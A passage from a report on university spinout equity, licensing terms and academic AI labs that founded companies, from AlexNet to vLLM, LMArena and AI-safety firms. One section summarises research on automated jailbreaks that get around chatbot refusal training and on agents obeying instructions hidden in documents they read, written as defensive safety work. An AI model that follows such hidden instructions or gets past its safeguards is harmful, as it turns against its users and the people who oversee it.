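| Investor | 250 | – | 20% |

The university's shares usually first appear in the company's annual confirmation statement, which lists the shareholders as of a single date. If the investor has bought in by then, the statement shows the university holding 20 percent, although the founders agreed to give it 25.

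Earlier editions of the report assumed that this happened to only a few companies, but Dealroom found that it happened to about 30 percent. Some had raised money unusually fast, while others had allocated shares to investors before the funding round closed. The new edition removes the investors' shares and compares only the shares that founders and universities received without paying for them. In the example, it would correctly record 25 percent.

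The effect on the average depends on how much of each company the investors held. If the true average was 25 percent, and investors held a fifth of the shares in 30 percent of companies, the old method would give 23.5 percent. If they held half the shares in those companies, it would give about 21 percent. Past stakes were therefore larger, and have since fallen more steeply, than the earlier editions suggested.

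Other changes in method make the editions hard to compare. Unlike earlier editions, the new one includes companies in which the university holds more than half the shares, about 5.5 percent of the sample. It also excludes shares that universities bought with cash. The Royal Academy of Engineering warns readers not to compare the new edition's stakes with those in past editions, so the fall over time has to be measured using only the new series.

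### What universities take now

In the new series, the average stake was 25 to 30 percent for companies formed between 2015 and 2019. It was still 25 percent in 2023, then fell below 20 percent in 2024 and to 16 percent in 2025. The 2025 figure is provisional because many companies formed that year have not yet filed the relevant documents.

The fall followed new guidance. In April 2023, TenU, a group of leading technology transfer offices, advised universities to take a stake of no more than 25 percent in a life-science spinout. A government-commissioned review that November recommended lower stakes in other sectors. The table compares the review's recommended ranges with the stakes universities took in 2024 and 2025 combined.

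| Sector | Average stake, 2024–25 | Recommended stake |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 20% | 10–25% |
| Hardware | 14% | 10–15% |
| Software, including most AI | 17% | 10% or less |

Universities take about the same stake in software spinouts as in other spinouts, with the two figures at 16 and 17 percent. The review had recommended smaller stakes in software because founders create most of the value after they leave the university. Universities seem to have cut their software stakes without setting them lower than those in other sectors, perhaps because many start from one standard stake for every sector.

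In 2025 the median stake was 11 percent, five points below the average, because a few universities still take large shares. The calculation leaves out the roughly one third of spinouts that have no university shareholder. If the same proportion of the 2025 companies had none, the average across all that year's spinouts would be about 11 percent. Some spinouts without a university shareholder will owe the university royalties instead.

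A founder's terms depend heavily on where she works. Between 2020 and 2025, the average university stake in a spinout was 10 percent at Imperial College London, 13 percent at Cambridge, 19 percent at Oxford, 30 percent at Manchester and 43 percent at Leeds. The Leeds figure is based on only 11 companies, and most of these years came before the guidance had much effect. These averages exclude shares that affiliated investment funds hold in return for helping with technology transfer. Counting those shares raises Oxford's average from 19 to 27 percent and Cambridge's from 13 to 21 percent.

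By February 2026, 69 universities had adopted the guidance, but Research England, the public body that kept the list, no longer updates it routinely. Applications to the Royal Academy of Engineering's fellowships for founders provide a small check on whether universities follow the guidance. In March 2025, about 11 percent of applicants faced a university stake above 25 percent, even though their universities said they were following the guidance. A year later, none did. The 25 percent threshold is the limit for life-science companies, so a software company giving up 20 percent would also pass this check.

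Negotiations also take time. When the Royal Academy of Engineering (2026) released the report, its director of enterprise said a spinout can take 12 to 18 months to launch. Another group could easily publish the ordering method in that time, leaving the founders little to license. An AI founder might reasonably give up another few percent of the company to finish negotiating in a month.

### Whether the stake affects investment

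Critics of large university stakes argue that they put investors off. Ulrichsen and Roupakia tested this with internal records from the technology transfer offices of 15 research universities, which produce about half of Britain's spinouts. The offices reported the stakes agreed at formation, so early dilution didn't distort the figures. The median stake was 20 percent for companies founded since 2015, and stakes ranged from 25 percent in pharmaceuticals and biotechnology to 10 percent in software.

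Differences in sampling and method may explain the gap between the 10 percent for software and the Academy's 17 percent. The Academy's sample includes many smaller universities, and its figure is an average, which a few large stakes can pull up. The two samples also cover different years and may define software differently.

Ulrichsen and Roupakia then looked at how much money each company raised in its first funding round, excluding grants. The typical first round was £600,000. The amount raised was only weakly related to the size of the university's stake, and the relationship differed between universities. At the four universities that produced the most spinouts, all in Oxford, Cambridge or London, the stake made almost no difference. At the others, companies in which the university held a middling stake raised slightly more than those in which it held a very small or very large one, but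 the peak was broad, spanning stakes of about 17 to 35 percent.

The spinouts that raised the most had given their universities slightly more equity than usual, with a median stake of 24 percent. Universities may ask for more when a company looks promising or when they have done more to help it, so this doesn't mean that a large stake attracts investors.

Some universities charge licence fees as well as taking shares, while others charge them mainly when they take little or no equity. Part of the recent fall in equity stakes could therefore be a switch from shares to fees, which Companies House filings don't show.

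The more important limit for openness is that the study includes only companies that were founded, so it misses academics who saw the terms and walked away. Ulrichsen and Roupakia say they did not examine whether stakes discourage academics from starting spinouts. The illustrative model, in which the founder walked away at 22 percent, used invented numbers, and Norway's reform was a far larger change than a cut from 25 to 16 percent. Nobody appears to have measured how founders respond to a cut of that size.

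HESA's public register of spinouts, launched in June 2025, gives each company's university, founding month and academic discipline, but not whether its founders published or held back their papers, data and model weights. A researcher could find the founders' names in company filings, match them to their papers and code, and see whether releases slowed as the founding date approached. She could then compare founders who gave up a 10 percent stake with those who gave up 40 percent. The study would still miss founders who avoided the university, and they may be the most secretive or the most open.

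### American figures

The main source on American universities is the annual licensing survey by AUTM, the association of university technology managers. *Taxing University Licensing Revenue is a Tax against U.S. Innovation and Growth*, a statement from AAU, an association of leading research universities, credits technology transfer with more than 19,000 startups between 1996 and 2020. That averages about 760 a year, well below the 1,080 formed in 2018.

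AAU gives totals of 580,000 inventions and nearly 150,000 patents for those years, both roughly 18 percent above the estimates that GAO cites. The totals may differ because one set includes hospitals and research institutes that the other leaves out.

In September 2026 the Bayh-Dole Coalition (2026) presented an analysis that adds five years of survey data, including the first breakdown by state. *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds* (Palmer, 2026) reported its headline result. The trillions in that title measure economic activity linked to university inventions. They don't show how much of that activity would have happened if universities had simply published the inventions, which is the comparison that matters for openness.

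None of these totals separates AI from other fields. Equity stakes in American spinouts are also harder to study than those in British ones, because private companies in the United States generally don't have to publish a list of their shareholders.

### Licence terms that are changing

In December 2026 the University of Texas at Austin introduced express licences for companies founded by its faculty, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students. Founders accept a standard set of published terms instead of negotiating. UT News' *Discovery to Impact Launches Express Licensing to Save UT Startups Time* (2026) says this can cut a process of more than three months to a single working day, once the university has reviewed any conflicts of interest. Founders can also repay patent costs over two years.

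Releasing a program under a permissive licence makes an exclusive licence to it nearly worthless, so founders have a reason to keep their code private while they negotiate. An express licence removes that wait and could make some code public sooner, though founders can still choose to keep their code private afterwards.

The scheme doesn't yet cover the ordering program because it is limited to physical sciences, medical devices and therapeutics. The university is still working on terms for software and copyright. Those terms could state whether founders may keep releasing code openly after taking a licence. Because every founder would get the same contract, this would settle the question for all of them.

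Other universities are changing how they divide the money. Since July 2026, WARF, the foundation that manages the University of Wisconsin-Madison's patents, has used a new formula that spreads more of the university's share across laboratories, departments and schools. The new formula probably has little effect on whether a research group publishes.

In Britain the pressure comes from the government's wish to keep successful companies in the country. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, is reviewing the intellectual-property conditions on its grants. Business Quarter's *UKRI reviews spinout intellectual property terms* (2026) quotes UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, describing the current conditions as "the most liberal of any research investor" in the G7 countries. When he spoke in September, UKRI had not published replacement terms. Conditions on selling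 or moving patents abroad could help keep companies in Britain, but could also make investors wary.

The same month, Research Agenda, a news service on research policy, reported that the government was considering an exit tax on spinouts. Lane opposes the idea and argues that Britain needs more long-term domestic investment instead. AI founders could easily avoid an exit tax by setting up the company abroad from the start and taking no licence, which would also keep them out of the spinout figures.

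The aim of keeping value in the UK is hard to reconcile with open release. UKRI says it has a responsibility to maximise the benefits to the UK from the intellectual property it funds, but foreign companies can get code or model weights posted online as soon as UK companies can. Conditions that apply only to patents would hardly affect this. If UKRI extended them to software and data, some groups might need permission to release work that they can now post without it.

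New York City has tried another approach, paying for laboratories in return for a share of the revenue. *Revenue Shares and a Seat at the Table* (Custer, 2026) describes two agreements. In October 2026 the city gave New York University $29.2 million towards a quantum laboratory. The university is adding $255 million, and city representatives will sit on the laboratory's executive board. In November the city committed $15.8 million to two engineering laboratories at Vanderbilt's new Manhattan campus, one of them for transport and energy technology. Vanderbilt will match the money, and the city will share revenue from any intellectual property the laboratories develop over ten years.

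Charities and state agencies often make such agreements, but several experts told Custer that they had never seen a city make one. The city earns nothing directly from a method that anyone can use for free, so its representatives may prefer licensing to open release. The amounts are small, though, and New York probably gains more from the jobs and companies that a laboratory attracts.

### The claim on half of patent income

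Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a much larger claim in September 2025, when he called for half the profit from federally funded university patents. He wanted to start with a few universities and then reach "a master deal" with the rest. According to Zhang, Lutnick said the money would pay for Social Security, the federal pension system.

The case for the claim is that taxpayers give universities more than $200 billion a year in grants, by Lutnick's account, and a private investor who paid for all of a company's research would expect a share of the profit. New York's agreements follow similar reasoning on a far smaller scale.

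Half of universities' royalties would be a tiny sum compared with the cost of Social Security. American universities earn a few billion dollars a year from licences, while Social Security costs more than a trillion. Stephen Ezell of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that the government already collects 20 times as much in taxes from university research parks as it would from half of universities' royalties. AAU says that most university patents earn little, and that the income already goes back into research and training.

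Opponents also expect fewer licences. C4IP (2025), a group that campaigns for strong patent rights, says that companies take on the risk of developing early inventions because the university can offer them a secure licence. Congress considered a similar profit share when it drafted the Bayh-Dole Act and dropped it after federal agencies concluded that it would deter licensing. However, a company pays the same royalty whether or not the university passes half of it to the government. The share would discourage licensing mainly because universities would have less money for patents and licensing staff, or might raise their prices to make up the loss.

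Some critics oppose both the tax and the patents. Zhang cites a 2018 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, which argues that exclusive licences keep other scientists from using basic biomedical knowledge, and that policy should reward universities for making discoveries freely available. This argument is stronger for AI than for drugs because AI companies have less need for an exclusive licence.

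Lutnick's claim has little legal support, because the Bayh-Dole Act gives the government no share of universities' licence income. The government could try to get one in three ways:

- Congress could amend the Act, and AAU has urged it to reject the idea.
- Agencies could write a share into new grants. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of Lutnick's department, issued a call for proposals in 2025 saying that it might require royalties or other revenue from the winners. A university could challenge such a term as inconsistent with the Act.
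- The government could bargain with individual universities. Its 2025 agreements with Columbia and Brown, which restored their federal funding, don't mention patents.

The march-in power that Lutnick threatened to use against Harvard gives an agency no claim on royalties. In October 2026, Allen was still defending the Act in *Abandoning Bayh-Dole Endangers U.S. Innovation*, this time against a proposal to manage federal research like a government venture fund.

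If the government took half of licence income, some technology transfer offices would file fewer patents, because fewer would earn back their cost. Inventors would also have less reason to report their work. Under Stanford's formula, if the government took its half first, the student and the professor would each get about $7,000 from $100,000 instead of $14,000. Both changes would favour early publication, but they could also lead a founder to leave with an idea she had never reported.

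A share limited to patents would not cover income from copyright. A technology transfer office could avoid the share by licensing the ordering program and leaving the method unpatented. It would then have no reason to delay the paper, but it would have only the program to sell, so it would be more likely to object if the student wanted to post the code.

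## Case histories of academic AI labs that founded companies

Company histories can show what founders did with their papers, code and data, which the spinout figures leave out. Researchers at Toronto and Berkeley published important AI work before they built companies on it, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon and ETH Zurich did the same with safety research. The cases differ mostly in who owned the work, what the university received, and what later became private.

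### DNNresearch and the sale to Google

Two graduate students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, created AlexNet, a neural network that labels photographs, with their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. Krizhevsky trained it on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house (Hsu, 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). The three published their paper in autumn 2012. Almost none of the leading computer vision papers used neural networks before it, and almost all of them did afterwards.

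According to Metz's *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (2021), within days of the paper's publication the Chinese company Baidu offered Hinton and his two students $12 million to work for it for a few years. Hinton asked if he could hear other offers first. He thought technology firms would pay far more to buy a company than to hire three academics, so he and the students formed DNNresearch, which had no products and no plans to make any. In December he auctioned it by email from a hotel room during the NeurIPS conference, and Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid. The price was still rising when Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million and sold to Google, because he cared more about where the research would go than about the money.

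The AlexNet paper almost certainly raised the price of DNNresearch. Anyone could read how AlexNet worked, so the bidders were mainly paying for the people who might produce the next result. Publication attracted buyers to DNNresearch, whereas it cost the professor's company in the illustrative model $2 million.

| Date | What became public | What happened to the rights |
|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Krizhevsky's earlier neural-network code | |
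| July 2012 | Preprint on dropout, a training method | |
| Autumn 2012 | AlexNet paper | The three form DNNresearch |
| December 2012 | | Auction ends; provisional patent application on dropout |
| March 2013 | | University announces the sale to Google |
| August 2013 | | Full patent application on dropout |
| 2014 | Full dropout paper; code for training on several graphics cards | |
| August 2016 | | Google receives the patent |
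| March 2025 | Original AlexNet code | |

The university had a claim on this work even though it ran on a home computer. The University of Toronto approved its *Inventions Policy* (2007) in June of that year. The April draft covers inventions, defined to include software, research data and know-how, that staff or students make with any use of university facilities or funds. It exempts private research unrelated to a person's university work, but a graduate student's project with his supervisor would be very unlikely to qualify for that exemption.

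Under this policy, the university and the inventors own an invention jointly at first. Inventors who want to commercialise it themselves can ask for sole ownership, which the university gives them. In return the university receives a quarter of the net revenue but no shares, may keep using the invention for research and teaching, and must consent to any later sale of the rights. The policy doesn't mention publication, so the inventors could publish whenever they liked. Toronto still lets inventors choose between these two routes, and calls this "Inventor's Choice" in its *Inventions Policy & Revenue Sharing*.

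A quarter of $44 million would have been $11 million, but the university may have received much less. The 2007 draft defines revenue as income from assigning or licensing an invention. The founders sold a company, and Baidu's first offer suggests that much of the price was for their future work, which the university didn't own. The revised *Inventions Policy* (2013) partly addressed this by counting the proceeds of selling shares as revenue. The university approved it seven months after announcing the sale, but had been drafting amendments since January 2012, before DNNresearch existed.

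The university's account, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, says its Innovations and Partnerships Office worked with the founders to complete the sale, but gives no financial terms. Google had recently given Hinton's group $600,000, and the deal included support for his graduate students. Much later, after Hinton won a Nobel Prize, Google gave the university 10 million Canadian dollars for a professorship in his name. The university matched the gift, according to its announcement, *U of T establishes new Hinton Chair in Artificial Intelligence*. The policy did not require these gifts, and the university might not have received them if it had bargained hard in 2012.

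### The dropout patent

A neural network trained on little data tends to memorise its examples and then do badly on new ones. Dropout, the method in the patent, reduces this by switching off a random half of the network's units for each training example, so that no unit can rely on particular others. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues described it in a July 2012 preprint, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*.

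The first patent application, a provisional one, was filed on 24 December, about three weeks after the auction. The preprint had already ruled out a European patent and started the one-year American grace period. Google filed the full application on 30 August 2013, more than a year after the preprint, so without the provisional application the inventors' own paper would have ruled out an American patent too.

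Google received the patent *System and method for addressing overfitting in a neural network* (Hinton, Krizhevsky and colleagues, 2016). Its main claim covers training a network on each example with some units disabled, chosen at random according to set probabilities. A fourth inventor, Nitish Srivastava, wasn't part of the three-person company, so Google must have acquired his rights separately. In April 2021 Google received another patent in the family, *System and Method for Addressing Overfitting in a Neural Network* (2021).

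The patent therefore didn't delay publication. It could still have restricted use, since dropout became a standard part of training neural networks and the first patent runs until about 2033. Analytics India Magazine discussed the power this gives Google but accepted that the company wouldn't pursue every data scientist who uses the method. Google doesn't appear to have sued anyone over dropout. Researchers kept using it as if it weren't patented, much as the surveyed biomedical researchers ignored the patents on things they used.

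However, they do so at Google's discretion. A university that had kept the patent could have used its licence to Google to reserve research rights for every non-profit institution, as the Nine Points recommend, but Toronto's policy reserved these rights only for Toronto itself.

### The AlexNet code

In the AlexNet paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) write that they make their graphics-card code "available publicly". Readers could download *cuda-convnet*, which Krizhevsky had posted in June 2011, but according to Hsu, Krizhevsky had since extended that code to run on several graphics cards for the larger ImageNet dataset. Krizhevsky posted a successor with this feature, *Fast convolutional neural networks in C++/CUDA* (2014), in June 2014, by which time he was working at Google.

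The exact 2012 code stayed private for more than twelve years. Google had acquired it when it bought the company. Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum in California, asked Krizhevsky about it in 2020, and Hinton then put the museum in touch with the right team at Google. The negotiations took five years, even though everyone involved seems to have wanted the release. Part of the work was identifying the correct version among several.

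The delay did little harm, because other people had rebuilt AlexNet from the paper and posted their versions. Hsu puts the paper's citations at over 172,000. But the code became private even though nobody chose to keep it secret. If the student and the professor sold a company that owned the ordering program, that program would also become private unless they had released it first, and no museum would ask for the code of a less famous program.

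The founders kept publishing after the sale. *Dropout*, by Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, gave the full account of the dropout method in an open journal in 2014. Hinton split his time between Google and the university, which said the deal protected his students' research autonomy. The founders were probably able to keep publishing largely because Google published a great deal of its own AI research in those years. Its DeepMind laboratory now holds some papers back for six months, so a founder who sells to a company that publishes openly today cannot be sure it will still do so in five years.

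### Free software and paid services at Berkeley

Founders from Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab followed another pattern, giving their software away and selling services around it. Ion Stoica, the lab's director, co-founded Databricks on the same principle. The lab's best-known recent program is vLLM, first released in 2023, which companies use to run language models for many users at once.

A language model generates its answer a word fragment at a time and keeps intermediate results in memory. Earlier programs reserved one unbroken block of memory for each answer, usually far larger than the answer needed. vLLM splits the results into small pieces that can be stored anywhere in memory, so less memory is wasted and the same hardware can serve more people. Woosuk Kwon and colleagues published the method in 2023, shortly after the lab released the code.

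In January 2026 Kwon, Stoica and others launched Inferact to commercialise vLLM. SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 people have contributed code to vLLM. Two other companies came from the same circle of researchers. RadixArk sells services based on SGLang, a rival of vLLM, and LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares AI models.

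| | Inferact | RadixArk | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic project | vLLM | SGLang | Chatbot Arena |
| Raised in 2026 | $150 million | $100 million | $150 million |
| Valuation | $800 million | $400 million | $1.7 billion |
| University money | UC Berkeley Chancellor's Fund | None named | UC Investments, which co-led the round |
| Sells, or plans to sell | A managed version of vLLM | Managed systems for training and running models | Evaluations for model makers |

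The University of California's role is unusual because it paid cash for its shares. UC Investments, which manages the university's assets, was one of the two lead investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). The British figures on university stakes leave out holdings of this kind. *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), by Cooley, the law firm that advised LMArena, gives $1.7 billion as the company's value after the investment, so all the investors in the round together bought about 9 percent of it. UC Investments' part of that is smaller than the stake most universities get without paying.

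None of the three companies has announced a licence from the university or a stake given in return for one. Inferact's founders hardly needed a licence to vLLM, because the lab had released it under Apache 2.0. The open release gave up most of what a technology transfer office could have sold, but the University of California could still buy into the companies like any other investor. Investing cash is riskier than receiving a stake in return for a licence, and a university with little money couldn't invest this way.

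It is less clear who could have licensed SGLang. TechCrunch's *Inference startup Inferact lands $150M to commercialize vLLM* reports that it began in Stoica's lab at Berkeley, as vLLM did. RadixArk's launch announcement traces it to LMSys, a non-profit founded by researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and elsewhere. With several universities involved, a technology transfer office would have had to agree terms with the others before granting an exclusive licence, a step that an open licence made unnecessary.

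### What Inferact and RadixArk keep open

Inferact has promised to keep vLLM open, and its launch statement, reprinted in StorageNewsletter (2026), says that the improvements it develops will go back to the community. It also seems to be planning a paid version that customers can use without running their own servers, and a job advertisement mentions monitoring and disaster recovery. RadixArk has the same arrangement. It builds on SGLang and on Miles, a program for training models. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia, AMD back $100M round for AI tooling startup RadixArk* (2026) notes that the company released Miles as open source in November 2025, so at least one new public program came from the company instead of the university.

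These promises are believable because openness helps both companies. RadixArk lists Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle among the users of SGLang, and a small closed product would have had trouble reaching them. The two projects also compete, so if either company kept its best improvements for paying customers, users could easily switch to the other's project. Both companies fit the case in the illustrative model where the founder gains from open release whatever the university's stake.

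The pressure in the other direction comes from investors, who have valued Inferact at $800 million and expect to sell for more. The company can't withdraw what it has already released, and with over 2,000 contributors it would struggle to change the licence on their code. It could more easily put its next big improvement into the paid version first. Several of vLLM's core maintainers, who help decide what goes into the free version, now work at Inferact. Software companies with no university background have tightened their terms once they needed more income, as the database company Redis did in 2024.

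Both companies are too new to judge. A useful test would be to record when each improvement appears in the paid service and in the free program, and check whether the gap between the two dates grows.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

LMArena sells something that doesn't work like software, and its conflict between openness and income has already surfaced. Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang built Chatbot Arena at Berkeley with grants and donations, according to *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product*, a TechCrunch report. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much like those of chess players, in which

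chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the votes. AI companies advertise their rankings, so a few points can be worth a lot to them.

The site also let companies test unreleased models under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an April 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere or at universities, criticised this. It found that Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and that companies could choose which scores to make public. It also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. A company with more of this data can tune its models to what visitors like.

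Picking the highest of many scores gives an inflated result, even if nobody cheats. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, and each score has a typical random error of 10 points. The highest score will be about 20 points too high on average, enough to make a model that should win 50 percent of the votes appear to win 53 percent. Any inflation shrinks as new votes come in. If the released model keeps its old votes and collects nine times as many new ones, the 20 points fall to about two. How much the practice distorted the list therefore depends on how soon after release people read it, and companies advertise in the first days.

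Chatbot Arena's team replied that it had announced its policy on unreleased models in 2024, that any company could use it, and that the paper contained factual errors. Some of the critics also work for a company whose models compete on the leaderboard. But the criticism had a clear example that same month, when a version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place and the version whose weights Meta released ranked far lower. The team said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and published more than 2,000 of the votes for people to check.

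The secret tests began while Arena was still an academic project, so the founding of the company didn't cause them. Arena ran them because model makers wanted to know how an unreleased model would do, and an academic site needed their cooperation. The company then turned this interest into income. TechCrunch reports that it worked with selected model makers when it began to look for revenue. Companies now pay for evaluations, and Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, reports that the income depends on how many evaluations they run. By June 2026 the site had collected 82 million votes.

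The companies on LMArena's public list are also its customers. In 2025, LMArena promised to remain neutral and open. It has good reason to keep the list honest, since customers wouldn't buy private tests if nobody trusted the list. But readers still can't see those tests, and customers would benefit from publishing only some of them. The student and the professor don't have this problem with their ordering method, because anyone who has the method can test it.

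### Safety companies from Carnegie Mellon and ETH Zurich

Companies that test AI for safety also sell private findings. Several came from university groups that had already published their methods.

| Company | Published by the founders or the company | Sold to clients |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan AI (Carnegie Mellon) | Methods for defeating safeguards and a way to resist them; results of public contests | Security tests of AI models, and filters |
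| LatticeFlow (ETH Zurich) | Software that proves a network's reliability; tests based on the EU's AI Act | Technical assessments of AI systems |
| Invariant Labs (ETH Zurich), now part of Snyk | A test for AI agents; a free security scanner | Protection for companies that use agents |

In July 2023 Andy Zou, Zico Kolter, Matt Fredrikson and colleagues, mostly at Carnegie Mellon, published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. It showed that a program could find ways around the training that makes chatbots refuse harmful requests, and that these methods often worked on commercial chatbots too. The group told the affected companies before publication and released its code. Zou, Kolter and Fredrikson then founded Gray Swan. In 2024 they and others published a defence that trains a model to stop responding when its internal activity starts to resemble the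 activity that produces harmful answers. Gray Swan used the idea in its products.

Publishing hardly changed after the company started. In 2025 Zou and colleagues reported on a public contest in which people tried to make 22 AI agents break their rules. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded. Nearly all the agents failed, and larger or more capable models were not reliably safer. A client who pays for a test gets a list of the ways its own product fails, and can decide whether to share it. Anthropic included Gray Swan's tests in its November 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4.5, but a client with embarrassing results has less reason to publish them.

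The ETH companies started from more defensive research. In 2018 a group around Martin Vechev and Petar Tsankov published a method that can prove that small changes to an image, such as in its brightness, will not alter a neural network's answer, and released software for it. LatticeFlow, which Vechev and Tsankov founded with others in 2020, sold tools for finding errors in companies' models and data. In October 2024 LatticeFlow, ETH and INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, published COMPL-AI, which turns the broad demands of the EU's AI Act into 18 technical requirements and tests models against them. Anyone can run the tests for free.

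Invariant Labs worked on agents, AI systems that read email, browse the web and use other software on their own. An agent may follow instructions that an outsider has hidden in a document it reads. In 2024 the company's founders and colleagues at ETH published AgentDojo, a test with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases that measures how often this happens and how well defences work. The company also released a free scanner for agent software. Snyk, a security company, bought Invariant Labs in June 2025.

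None of these companies has published its terms with its university. Carnegie Mellon became known for its standard offer of a licence in return for about 5 percent of the company, but Gray Swan may not have needed one. Its founders' most valuable assets were their skill and reputation, and they had already released much of their code. A licence may also have been unnecessary at ETH, where researchers can release code without asking the technology transfer office. Patents probably did not matter much to any of the three companies, because their best-known methods were public before anyone outside had paid for them.

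### Whether safety work has more reason to be open

Safety researchers have a stronger reason than most to publish their methods. A company can see whether the ordering method saves money, but it can't easily see whether a safety test misses something, so other people have to attack the test. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute tried stronger attacks on AgentDojo than those in the published version, and the share that succeeded against one agent rose from 11 to 81 percent. If AgentDojo had been a private product, its owner might have kept telling customers that the agent resisted nearly nine in ten attacks.

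Open methods also help a safety company commercially, as free software helps Inferact. COMPL-AI is worth more to LatticeFlow if regulators and model makers adopt it, and they are unlikely to adopt a test they can't read. In this respect, the company's commercial interest mostly matches the public interest.

The lab and the company it founded differ over whether to publish findings. A bank that has its chatbot tested doesn't want its customers, or criminals, to read the report. Confidentiality is reasonable until the flaw is fixed, and security researchers generally accept it for a period. But a contract can keep the finding private permanently, even though the same weakness may exist in products that nobody has tested. Testers also have a legitimate reason to withhold some test questions, because model makers can train on published ones, which makes the test easier without making the model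 safer. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a tester is withholding questions for this reason or only to protect sales.

Independence is another problem. Kolter has sat on OpenAI's board since August 2024 and chairs its safety committee. Few companies make leading models, so a testing company would lose too much business if it offended many of them. An academic group that publishes an unflattering result can lose only its access to the model, though that is a serious loss.

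Safety spinouts probably publish their methods at least as freely as other AI companies, but their findings less freely than a university group would. Counting their papers would not show how many findings they withhold. If a spinout needs a licence from its university, the technology transfer office could ask in return for the right to publish anonymised findings after a fixed time. No university is known to have done this, and it might have little power to insist, since these founders can often do without a licence.

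### What case histories can show

These histories show that a patent can follow a preprint without delaying it, that code can become private through a sale even if nobody intended that, and that an academic project can come to depend on the companies it ranks. They provide very little evidence of how often these things happen. They also can't show what would have happened under different conditions, such as if the University of Toronto had taken a large stake in DNNresearch.

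Case histories over-represent famous successes, which makes open publication look more common among academic founders than it is, because people become famous in AI largely by publishing. Suppose that, of 100 academic founders, 30 publish their main result first and 70 keep it for the company. If one in ten of those who publish becomes well known, but only one in fifty of the others, there will be about three famous founders from the first group and one or two from the second. Roughly two thirds of the well-known cases will then involve open publication, although only 30% of all founders published. These numbers are invented, but the bias is surely real. A professor who took an unpublished idea into a company that failed would not appear in museum archives or funding announcements.

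## How academics have handled results judged dangerous to publish

When the founders in these company histories kept something private, it was usually because of a sale or a customer. Researchers have also held results back because they feared how others would use them. This is rare, so the record consists mostly of a few famous cases in nuclear physics, cryptography, biology and AI. Researchers, journals, companies or governments usually made the decision. Technology transfer offices were involved in only a few cases, always through a patent.

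| Case | What happened | Who decided | Part played by a technology transfer office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission, 1939–40 | Physicists held back papers, some until after the war | Researchers and journal editors | None |
| RSA encryption, 1977 | MIT researchers published, then MIT filed for a patent | The researchers | Patented and licensed the method |
| George Davida's cipher, 1978 | The patent office imposed secrecy for about two months | A defence agency | Filed the application that led to the order |
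| Bird flu, 2011–12 | Two papers appeared in full after months of delay | Government advisers, journals and the authors | None known |
| Gene drives, from 2014 | Researchers published, and one hoped to limit use with a patent | The researchers | Controls the licence terms |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI released a language model in stages | The company | None |
| Evo 2, 2025 | Researchers released a model trained without data on some viruses | The researchers | None known |
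| Encryption weaknesses, 2026 | Two companies withheld their methods | The companies, after consulting the US government | None |

### Szilard's secret patent and the fission papers

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933. If an atom hit by one particle released two, each of those could hit another atom, and the energy released would grow very quickly. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reports that Szilard feared the consequences and took out a patent because scientists then had no other way to control how people used their work. An ordinary patent would have published the idea, so he asked the British government to keep his patent secret. The War Office refused in October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

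Szilard's secret patent protected very little, because he didn't know which element would work and the reactions he described would not have made a bomb. In *The Intellectual Migration* he recalls giving up on the idea and suggesting to the Admiralty in December 1938 that it withdraw the patent. Within weeks he heard that uranium atoms could split, and he took the suggestion back. The patent also harmed his reputation among British physicists, who suspected that he wanted money.

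In 1939 Szilard tried to persuade physicists to stop publishing. He and Enrico Fermi, working in separate teams at Columbia University, had found that a splitting uranium atom releases about two neutrons, enough to make a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi thought secrecy was wrong but agreed to ask the journal to wait. Szilard's group then proposed that physicists everywhere keep submitting papers to journals, to establish who was first, but that the journals delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

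The plan let physicists withhold results without losing credit for them, but it failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join. The group believed in open science and doubted that everyone else would keep quiet. It also needed published results to raise money for work on nuclear power, and thought that manuscripts passing between four countries would leak. That April it published its estimate of the number of neutrons released by fission, and the Columbia physicists published too.

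Physicists did largely censor themselves about a year later, after the war had begun. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journals to send sensitive papers to a committee, which could ask authors to delay publication. Some of these papers appeared in 1946 with the original submission date, so their authors kept the credit. Physicists also withheld the finding that pure graphite could serve in a reactor. German physicists had tested impure graphite and turned to heavy water, which was much scarcer. Historians disagree about how much withholding the finding mattered, but it is one of the best examples of secrecy doing some good. Secrecy was easier because few laboratories could do the work and those in the agreement feared the same enemy. Neither condition holds for AI research today, because thousands of groups in competing companies and countries do it.

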